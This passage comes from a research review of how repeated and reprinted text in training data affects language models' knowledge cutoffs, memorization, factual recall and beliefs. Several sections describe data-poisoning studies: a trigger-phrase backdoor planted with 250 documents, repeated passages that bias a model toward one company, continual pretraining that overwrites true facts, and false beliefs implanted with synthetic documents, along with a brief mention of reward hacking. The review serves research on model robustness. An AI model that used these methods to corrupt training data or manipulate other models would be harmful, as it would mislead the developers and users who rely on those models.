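| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

GPT-NeoX-20B, the oldest model in the table, was trained on the Pile and has a gap of only six months. The newer models have gaps of three to five years. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't search the newer corpora for old Wikipedia copies, so Cheng and colleagues' explanation is plausible for these models but unconfirmed.

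Across 13 models, the verb-tense test missed the end of the training data by an average of about 10 months, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia test. This is probably because old copies distort the Wikipedia test more. An outdated Wikipedia page competes directly with the current version, but text from 2018 seldom mentions 2022, so repeating it has little effect on which verb a model predicts after "In 2022 there". A model can therefore learn a lot from 2023 text and still fit the 2018 version of Wikipedia.

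Tests with questions also suggest that models can give outdated answers, which low perplexity on old pages doesn't prove by itself. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested models on 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. Before instruction tuning, the OLMo 2 models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. After tuning, they declined to answer 54% of the time and gave the current answer 25% of the time.

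Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found a similar lag in Llama 2. They wrote about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. The model's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. Further training to make the model answer as of 2022 improved its score for that year by up to 62%. They chose the training examples from questions the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so much of the gain probably came from newer knowledge it had stored but didn't use by default.

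These outdated answers could have causes other than copying. By 2023, writers had had five years to mention the 2018 Winter Olympics but only one to mention those of 2022, so the older answers would appear in more documents even if nobody copied anything. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the training data covered recent years thinly, but they left that check to later work. The same lag in coverage could leave a model with an outdated picture of AI itself.

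When a model's training corpus is secret, researchers can only ask it questions about events from different dates and see when the answers get worse. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which scores suddenly dropped. The models they tested have since been superseded. Scores for xAI's Grok-4 dropped for news from about November 2024, its declared cutoff. Scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped for news from September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues list for it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, had one drop at February 2023 and another at December 2024. Its average score was 1.25 before the first drop, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second.

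Pęzik and colleagues suggest that double drops may reflect separate phases of training. Their results make this doubtful for the earlier drop, because 11 models from nine developers have a drop dated to 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine developers' training schedules are unlikely to match so closely. A change in the questions, or in a web source that all nine used, seems a more likely cause. Refusals also complicate the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions before the first drop and 47% of those between the two drops.

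The stories behind the questions appeared in an average of 10 outlets each, so the results apply to widely carried news. A model's knowledge of stories that only one outlet ran might fade earlier.

Models can also know about events after their stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing of any events from November 2023 onward. When its instructions gave November 2023 as its cutoff, it produced information about the November 15 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which had been announced only a week before it took place. Asking a model what it knows can therefore make its knowledge look older than it is.

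### Dates printed on copied articles

A reprint can also carry a misleading date. If the council voted in March and an aggregator republishes the bridge story in June under that day's date, a model might learn that the vote took place in June. Such errors would make events seem more recent than they were, whereas the old Wikipedia copies made models' knowledge older.

Nobody appears to have tested whether dates on republished articles mislead models about when events happened. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) asks models for the day, month and year of events from Wikipedia's pages about individual years, and measures how far off their answers are. It doesn't trace the errors to dates in the training data, so it can't show whether a model was misled by a reprint or just didn't know the date.

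The closest experiment concerns search results. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) adds invented publication dates to 100 ranked passages, starting with 1926 for the top result and moving one year later with each lower rank, to 2025 for the last. A language model then ranks the passages with and without the dates. This measures whether a date in the prompt changes a passage's rank, not what the model would learn from that date in training.

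A direct test could use an open corpus and events whose true dates are known. Researchers would find reprinted articles about each event, record their printed dates, and check whether the model's dating errors tend toward those dates. To rule out other causes, they could train two models on the same articles, one with the original dates and one with the reprint dates.

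## Training experiments with repeated passages

In real corpora, the most reprinted stories are usually also the most important ones. An experimenter can separate repetition from importance by adding passages to the training data and choosing at random how many copies of each to include. If a model then recites the passages with 64 copies but not those with one, importance can't explain the difference.

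### The recall test

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a well-known case of a model repeating news articles word for word. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduced long stretches of Times articles when given their opening sentences. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training corpus, so outsiders can't tell how many copies of each article it contained.

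In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They chose passages of up to 500 tokens that occurred between two and about 900 times in that corpus. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens (roughly 25 words) of each passage and had it choose the most probable token at each step. The model passed only if it produced all 50 tokens exactly.

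Each doubling of the number of copies raised the pass rate by about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. A reader who asks a chatbot a short question about a story will therefore see much less memorized text than appeared in this test.

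These percentages come from a sample weighted towards heavily repeated text, so they don't describe the whole corpus. To check whether the models could simply have guessed the passages, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

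The study relied on copies that were already in the Pile, which makes the effect of each copy hard to isolate. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) searched most of the Pile for near-copies of repeated 100-token passages. Almost 30% of the passages they sampled had at least one near-copy differing in four tokens or fewer, and 10% had more near-copies than exact copies. A passage counted as having 40 copies might therefore have had 80 or more, including near-copies.

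### Passages planted on purpose

*Hubble* avoided this problem by planting the passages itself. It assigned each one at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and deleted 7,540 other documents that overlapped with the planted text. It trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The planted texts included extracts from old books, invented biographies, and 1,000-character extracts from Wikipedia articles on recent events, which stood in for news.

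Exact recall is all or nothing, so the team also looked for weaker traces. They compared a model's loss on planted passages with its loss on similar passages left out of training. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen left-out one. A score of 0.5 means no detectable trace, and 1 means every planted passage had a lower loss than every left-out one. All these models trained on 500 billion tokens.

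| Copies planted | 1B model, book extracts | 8B model, book extracts | 8B model, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy had almost no effect. On book extracts, the smaller model needed 64 copies to reach the score the larger one reached with 16. The bridge story, with 12 copies, falls in the range where the larger model's score starts to rise.

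A model must be trained on more copies of a passage to recite it than to show a detectable trace of it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia extract measurably lowered the loss, but exact recall began to rise only at 16 copies.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* that larger models need fewer copies to memorize even random sequences of zeros and ones, so a better grasp of language can't fully explain their advantage. They also found that training on many such sequences made models quicker to memorize new ones. Their models were small, and nobody has shown how much this effect contributes in a model trained on ordinary text.

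Models sometimes seem to recite a passage that appeared only once in the training data. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, many of these passages follow a template or consist of common phrases, so a model can reconstruct them without having memorized them. A model could pass the recall test this way on a weather bulletin or a stock market summary.

In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), prompts taken from the start of a repeated excerpt led models to reproduce much more of the original text than prompts taken from random points inside it. For news, this would favour recall of the opening paragraphs, where reporters usually set the framing. Shortened reprints also tend to keep the opening, so the training data may contain more copies of it than of the rest of the report.

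### Corpus size and timing

The same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus. *Hubble* planted identical passages in both corpora and found that, on nearly every task, memorization grew more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus of 500 billion tokens. It concludes that memorization depends on how often a passage occurs relative to the size of the corpus.

If that holds in much larger corpora, a model may memorize little of the exact wording of a story it sees a dozen times. In *Olmo 3*'s 5.9 trillion training tokens, 12 copies of the bridge story would amount to one per 490 billion tokens, about the same rate as one copy in *Hubble*'s larger corpus, where the scores were barely above chance. However, *Hubble* compared only two corpus sizes, and the largest commercial models have many more than 8 billion parameters, which would increase memorization.

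Timing also has a large effect. The team trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, each with the planted passages confined to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized the passages. When the copies came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had received the same copies throughout training. This happened because memorization increased while the copies were arriving, peaked after the last one, and then faded. Tests during training showed this pattern even for passages with 256 copies.

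*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that much memorization in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model happens early in training, which seems to point the other way. But that study started from passages already known to be memorized. Copies of a repeated passage can also recur throughout a shuffled corpus, and early memorization can last if later copies keep refreshing it.

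Developers normally shuffle the pretraining corpus, so copies of the bridge story would be scattered across the run even if every newspaper had printed it on the same day. Continual pretraining on recent news instead puts all the copies near the end of training. A widely reprinted story from the latest update could therefore leave more of its wording in the model than a story reprinted just as often in the original corpus.

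### Harm to the rest of the model

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting text outside its training data. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, usually with 90% unique text and 10% copies of a small subset. Repeating 0.1% of the data about 100 times did the most harm to a model with 800 million parameters, raising its loss on new text almost to that of a model with 340 million parameters.

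Repeating a larger subset fewer times did less damage, as did repeating a smaller subset many more times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the worst case lies in between because the model can still memorize the subset, but only by using much of its capacity.

Repeated training data did the most damage to models' ability to copy text from earlier in the prompt, a skill they use constantly. With only 3% repeated data, models in the worst setting performed on ordinary text as if they were up to 15% smaller. On a test that repeated one paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times, they performed as if they were up to three times smaller. Repetition in the training data also weakened induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

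In 2022 the team trained every model on the same number of tokens, which was far too many for the small ones and too few for the large ones by later standards. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with token counts that grew with model size. Copies again made up 10% of the training tokens, and damage again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. At the peak, loss on new text was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. Loss falls slowly as computing power increases, so for the largest model, with 344 million parameters, the worst setting was equivalent to wasting about a third of the computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues used only six runs to fit the conversion from loss to computation, so they have more confidence in the peak than in the exact amount of computation wasted.

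The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 in a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 in the one with 344 million. Their fitted formula, for a model with N parameters, is

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about seven repeats, which is within the range of an ordinary wire story. But that model would be 23 times larger than any they tested, and they warn that the formula must fail at some point because it eventually gives less than one repeat.

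Copied news alone probably doesn't cause damage on this scale, because it makes up too little of a general web corpus. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) varied the repeated share in models with 45 million parameters and found that the damage grew with the share raised to the power 1.63, when the strain that repetition put on the subset stayed the same. Doubling the share would roughly triple the damage, and reducing it from 10% to 1% would cut the damage to about a fortieth. Consistent with this, the *Hubble* team's planted passages made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not measurably reduce the models' general abilities. Login notices and page templates, which can occur hundreds of thousands of times, are more likely to cause trouble than agency stories.

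The risk is greater for a developer who trains on a news archive or repeats favoured newspapers several times. The harm from repetition depends on the kind of text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeated mathematics was nearly as useful as new mathematics, but heavily repeated Wikipedia text was a poor substitute for new articles. News is probably closer to Wikipedia, since both are full of specific names, dates and events.

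### What an edited copy adds

Reprints are rarely exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an edited copy contributes to memorization of the original. They generated 100-token passages and made nine edited versions of each. They then inserted each original and its variants into a collection of books and continued training a model on the books. Using a loss-based test like *Hubble*'s, they estimated how many exact copies would have produced the same memorization of the original, and from that calculated how much one edited copy contributes relative to an exact copy.

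| Edit | Value of one edited copy (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Blocks shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | about 0.53 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The two rows on replaced tokens cover four models from different developers, and the other rows cover a single GPT-Neo model. All the models were small, and Shilov and colleagues note that larger models trained from scratch might respond more to meaning.

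In these tests, shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones often turned a passage into nonsense, yet each such copy was worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. The paraphrases worth the most also kept the most four-token runs from the original.

Most edits to reprinted news have even less effect than the mildest ones in the table. A new headline or a missing credit leaves the paragraphs below unchanged, so those paragraphs are exact copies. A reprint cut to 280 words adds an exact copy of the part it keeps and nothing for the rest. The training data would therefore contain nearly 12 full copies of the bridge story's body. If each newspaper wrote its own headline, each headline would appear only once, and the model would be much more likely to memorize the agency's text than any particular headline.

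Rewrites add less than close reprints. If six of the 11 reprints are rewrites, the original and the five close reprints count as six copies. At the paraphrase values of 0.13 to 0.34 copies each, the rewrites add 0.8 to 2.0 more, for a total of about seven or eight. This assumes that the contributions add up, and a tabloid version that shares almost no wording with the agency's might count for less than any of the paraphrases tested.

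Rewrites may still influence training in ways that a test of wording misses. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction in which each of 1,000 documents would push a model's weights with the direction for its translation into Chinese, French or German. In weaker models, the two directions were often no more similar than those for two unrelated English documents, but they grew more similar as models became more capable.

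This is consistent with the finding about wording. A German version of the bridge story can do little to help a model recite the English one, but it could strengthen the same association between the closure and the budget. Kazdan and colleagues didn't test this by training models on translations. They measured the effect of repetition on training with exact copies, as a worst case, because they couldn't train models large enough to recognize translations as duplicates.

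### From wording to facts

*Hubble* came closer to testing this with biographies of invented people. One set of models was trained on identical copies of each biography. Another was trained on copies that were each paraphrased differently but kept all the person's details, such as birthplace and university. *Hubble* then tested whether the models could pick a missing detail from a list.

When the prompt contained the rest of the biography in its original wording, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies scored 100% and the one trained on paraphrases scored 89%. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better on biographies with many copies. Paraphrasing had tied the details less closely to one text and made them easier to retrieve in a new context. If news works the same way, a large model could learn the reason for the bridge closure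 better from a dozen rewrites of the story than from a dozen reprints, even though it would memorize less of the agency's wording.

Varied copies didn't always help. Models trained on paraphrased exam questions with their answers scored no better than chance on the original questions. In another test, models trained on multiple-choice questions were tested on the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences, and their accuracy fell as the number of training copies rose.

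In the team's test with pairs of equivalent sentences, many of them from news articles, models began to prefer the planted version after as few as four copies. Part of a report's framing lies in its wording, so a model that prefers a news agency's phrases could repeat some of the agency's framing in its own text, though this preference doesn't measure what the model believes.

Training on the biographies doesn't measure belief either. No other document in the corpus gave the invented people a different birthplace or university, so the models never trained on conflicting accounts. In the bridge example, there are two other explanations besides the agency's. An experiment on belief would have to include such conflicting claims and vary how often each one appears.

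## Training experiments with repeated claims

A model trained on repeated copies of a story may learn to recite it without being able to answer questions about it. Its ability to answer them depends largely on how much the copies differ from one another. If the model already gives a different answer, whether repetition can replace that answer also depends on the rest of the training text.

### Reworded copies and usable knowledge

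For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small models only on these biographies until the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly. To teach the question format, they then trained the models on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

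| Text about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One biography with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words, facts in varying order | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the model stored the text but mostly couldn't use it. A model five times larger also failed, even after training on each biography 1,350 times.

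To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until it reached the words just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. When the model had been trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifier was right nearly every time as soon as the person's name appeared. A question gives the name but none of the other sentences, so only the model trained on five biographies per person could answer it.

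Reprints of the bridge story have the same weakness as the single biography. They always mention the budget after the same opening sentences, which a user's question won't contain. But the effect should be milder in an ordinary web corpus, which has plenty of questions and answers, and many events that several reporters described in their own words. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers into pretraining, accuracy with one biography per person rose to 86.6%. Rewording some people's biographies also improved the answers about everyone else.

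Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) got a less clear-cut result in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo and continued the normal training, but added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. A model received each passage ten times, once every 100 training steps, either as identical copies or in a new paraphrase each time. They tracked the probability the model assigned to a key phrase in the original sentence, in a reworded sentence, and in a sentence that combined several facts from the passage.

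The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank as training went on with other text. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, even for the reworded sentences. But the gains from identical copies generally also faded faster, and by the end of the test the two methods were about level. (In the most fully trained version, the gains on combined facts faded slightly faster after paraphrases.)

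Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Chang and colleagues' reworded sentences stayed close to the original and gave the model a lot of context, while Allen-Zhu and Li's questions gave only a name. In *Hubble*'s tests on biographies, results differed in the same way between prompts with plenty of context and prompts with only a name.

Chang and colleagues also suggest that a model can't learn a fact if the gain from one exposure disappears before the next. Their passages recurred about every 0.4 billion tokens. In a shuffled corpus the size of *Olmo 3*'s, the 12 copies of the bridge story would be about 490 billion tokens apart, more than a thousand times as far. If this is right, the model might never learn enough from those copies to give a usable answer, but it might if it saw the same copies in a short round of continual pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) also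 finds that timing matters. Frequency alone did not determine whether a 1-billion-parameter model learned or forgot a fact, and the model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 training steps.

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, trained Llama 2 on 117 real news articles published after its training data ended, then asked it 468 questions about them. Training on the articles alone helped only modestly. Adding paraphrases, up to 40 per article, raised accuracy steadily, and adding question-and-answer versions raised it further. But they did not train a model on 40 identical copies of each article for comparison, so some of the gain may simply come from more training on the same facts.

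Paraphrases may help partly because they stop the model from relying on one exact wording. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) reduced the need for paraphrases with a much cruder method, replacing random tokens in the input while still training the model to predict the original text.

Content farms therefore matter more than one would conclude from counting near-duplicates. Deduplication often misses rewrites, and models may learn the original's claims better from rewrites than from other copies. The way a farm rewrites probably matters too. Replacing words with synonyms sentence by sentence keeps the facts in the same order, as in the 41% row of the table. A language model told to restructure the article would produce something closer to the 96.6% row. If a farm's software garbles a fact, models learn the garbled version from its rewrites. However, none of these experiments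 used real farm pages.

### Replacing a true answer with a false one

In all the experiments above, the models learned something new. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) instead used continual pretraining to try to overwrite facts that models already knew. They tested four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Each item in their dataset is a question with a true answer and a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. They generated many short texts for each item in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic papers. In one of the false news reports, the organizers of a street hockey tournament ask players to bring a rubber ball, described as the object that hockey players hit back and forth. The dataset has 212 items, but to save computation they trained on 52. They made the false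 answer appear in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the training texts.

They measured belief as the difference between two log-likelihoods:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

Suppose a model gives the true answer, "Paris", a probability of 0.60 and the false answer, "Marseille", 0.02. The difference between their log probabilities is −0.51 − (−3.91) = 3.40, which is positive because the true answer is more likely. If training changes the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.50, the false answer becomes more likely and the difference falls to −2.30 − (−0.69) = −1.61.

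The measure adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, since each extra token lowers the total. This hardly matters here because few of the answers have more than one token, but it would matter for the bridge, where "to save money" is compared with the longer "because it was unsafe". The measure also ignores every answer except the two being compared, so Churina and colleagues had the models write answers as well and sorted these into correct, false and unclear.

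| False share of training texts | False answers, all models | Average preference in the final layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

The last column uses only the first token of each answer and seems to come from the model with 3 billion parameters. The largest model had the highest rate of false answers, about 64%. Unclear answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35% whatever the share of false claims, so the training replaced true answers with false ones and didn't just make the models less certain.

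The paper's abstract describes a false share of 50–100% as "moderate poisoning" that flips over 55% of responses. That fits the results at the two highest shares but not at 50%, where the rate was only about half as high. With an even split, the models still gave the true answer about as often as the false one, or more often. The average internal preference of −1.5 looks worse, because it means the false answer was typically about 4.5 times as probable as the true one. A few items with very large shifts could explain this difference, since they would lower the average without changing many answers.

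The share of false preferences often stayed level for a long stretch of training and then rose quickly. When all the texts were false, a clear shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The paper gives this as about 100,000 tokens, but at its stated 1,024 tokens per step it would be about a million. The measure may exaggerate how sudden the rise was, because it counts an item as flipped once ΔLL drops below zero. A gradual decline from +0.2 to −0.2 therefore looks like a jump, and several similar items could cross zero at about the same time.

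The false answers carried over to some new settings. The models also gave fewer correct answers to questions in Russian, but their wrong answers were more often unclear than false. When asked to justify a false answer, models from early in training gave fluent explanations, such as that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 training steps, models still gave the false answer, but their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Scores on a commonsense reasoning test fell sharply, far more than after the same kind of training on true texts. This fits poorly with the abstract's claim that the false facts left overall performance intact.

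The experiment's main limitation is that the training text covered only these 52 items. Based on the paper's settings, training used about 12 million tokens, or up to 240,000 per question. A real update would consist mostly of text on other subjects, and much of the text about France would still give Paris as the capital. Churina and colleagues also kept the total amount of text fixed, so each added false text replaced a true one. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the share of false texts from the effect of their number.

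The texts were also all worded differently, which makes them more like rewrites or separate reports than reprints. Metales and colleagues point out that earlier work on repeated claims doesn't distinguish copies from independent sources, and they built a test around a model that keeps learning from copied reports. For these reasons, the table above can't be applied to the 86% of documents that blame the budget in the bridge example.

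### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger phrase

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute showed that a small number of planted documents can change how a model behaves. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

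So the number of planted documents determined success, and their share of the corpus hardly mattered. The result was different in *Hubble*, where the same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. But *Hubble* planted ordinary prose, and other ordinary prose can gradually weaken a model's memory of it. When a trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, no other text gives the model a different continuation for it, so adding more clean text does little to weaken the association. Even so, when Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger and then continued training on clean text only, the behaviour slowly weakened.

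Changing a model's belief about the capital of France is different, because a larger corpus contains more pages that name Paris. Each of those pages trains the model to give the true answer in the same context where the false documents train it to give another. The number of false documents needed should therefore grow with the amount of text that contradicts them. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow, triggered behaviours, so their result doesn't mean that 250 copies of a false news story would make a model believe it.

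An obscure local event is somewhere in between. Only two other reports compete with the agency's account of the bridge, and doubling the corpus with pages about other subjects wouldn't add a third. A modest number of copies could therefore affect what a model learns about the bridge more than what it learns about a subject as well documented as Paris. However, Souly and colleagues' 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, as much text as roughly 800 copies of the 400-word bridge story.

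In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated passages could make a model favour one company over a rival, which is closer to belief. They pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on real web text and added short passages that favoured one company, such as Boeing over Airbus. They used 40 passages for each pair of companies and repeated them until they made up a chosen share of the training tokens. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the promoted company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The table gives the results for the largest model.

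| Planted share of tokens | Favours promoted company before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The smallest share of planted text, 0.001%, produced a shift of 11 points. For a model of this size, that is about 520,000 tokens, which would be roughly 260 copies of each passage. A hundred times as much planted text produced less than twice the shift.

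Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, removed most of the effect, even though the tuning data never mentioned the planted claims. The largest model kept less than 15% of the shift it had at the highest share, while the smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40%. If this holds for news, a framing could be easy to detect in a base model but nearly undetectable in the chatbot made from it. The study tested small models on only three pairs of companies. Web pages also disagree about whether Boeing is better than Airbus, and a factual claim that most pages contradict would probably be harder to plant.

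Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the planted text, as some developers now do with web pages before training. About two thirds of the one-sided claims remained after rewriting. Rewriting a corpus to improve its style therefore won't reliably remove slanted claims.

### Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately implant false beliefs in language models for experiments. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 documents that all supported one false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the result.

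The models applied the beliefs in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, rather than only reciting them. They usually kept the beliefs through four turns of counterarguments from another model, and even when the prompt warned that their training had included something false. They were less consistent about claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

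Such training also generalises only to a limited extent. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour, but reward hacking still led to wider misbehaviour.

News about recent events may be the easiest material to implant in a model. Some of Slocum and colleagues' false claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025, so no earlier text contradicted them. In a smaller model, a classifier for signs of falsehood in the model's internal state caught most of the implanted claims but none of those about recent events. The answers to direct questions are weaker evidence that recent news is easier to implant, because many of the false versions left out a surprising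 event and were already plausible to the original model.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents, and several of their results bear on copying:

- False beliefs typically appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.
- For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones, as long as the total amount of training stayed the same. For one implausible claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.
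- Paraphrases of a single description changed the answers to direct questions about as well as varied documents did, but were much less effective in tasks that used the claim indirectly.

A dozen copies is far fewer than 2,000 documents. The 2,000 documents also made up half of a short final round of training, which gave them much more influence than they would have in a full corpus. In that setting, neither repetition nor paraphrasing kept a model from learning a plausible claim.

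The apparent quality of the source made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models adopted the false claims about equally often. A content farm's page might therefore influence a model as much as the newspaper article it copied. But all the documents in this test agreed, so it doesn't show what models learn when a reliable source contradicts an unreliable one.

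## Tests of whether models count copies as separate sources

In the experiments with implanted beliefs, all the added documents agreed, so the models never had to choose between sources. Other researchers put repeated or conflicting reports directly into a prompt and ask a model to decide. These tests don't change the model's weights, so they apply most directly to chatbots that retrieve news and to systems in which one model chooses what another will learn.

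### A trusted source against a repeated one

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. For each pair of tables that disagreed on one detail, such as the birth date of an invented woman called Sarah Kim, a model had to pick one of the two answers. Each table came from an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had learned about the woman or the sources.

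To isolate the influence of the source, Schuster and colleagues compared the probability of answer A with and without source names:

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.70 when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, the source preference (SP) is +0.15. The researchers ran every pair in both orders because many of the models strongly favoured the first or the second table regardless of its content.

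All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both kinds of individual. Across all models, government ranked first, then newspapers, then individuals. Models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations. When "Can't be answered" was a third option, most models seldom chose it, although the prompt didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

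Repetition reversed this ranking. Schuster and colleagues paired one government table with a conflicting answer from social media, and arranged the support for the social media answer in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.2 points |

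In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the social media answer. In the third, the models still preferred the government's answer. A second supporter therefore made little difference unless the text appeared twice, and repeating the text worked almost as well with only one supporter. This suggests that the models responded mostly to the repetition and hardly at all to the number of supporters.

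An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then tried further training on Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a student to minimize

L = 0.2 · D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 · D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

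D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original model's. The second trains the student to answer a prompt that contains a repeated table the way the teacher answers the same prompt without the repeat.

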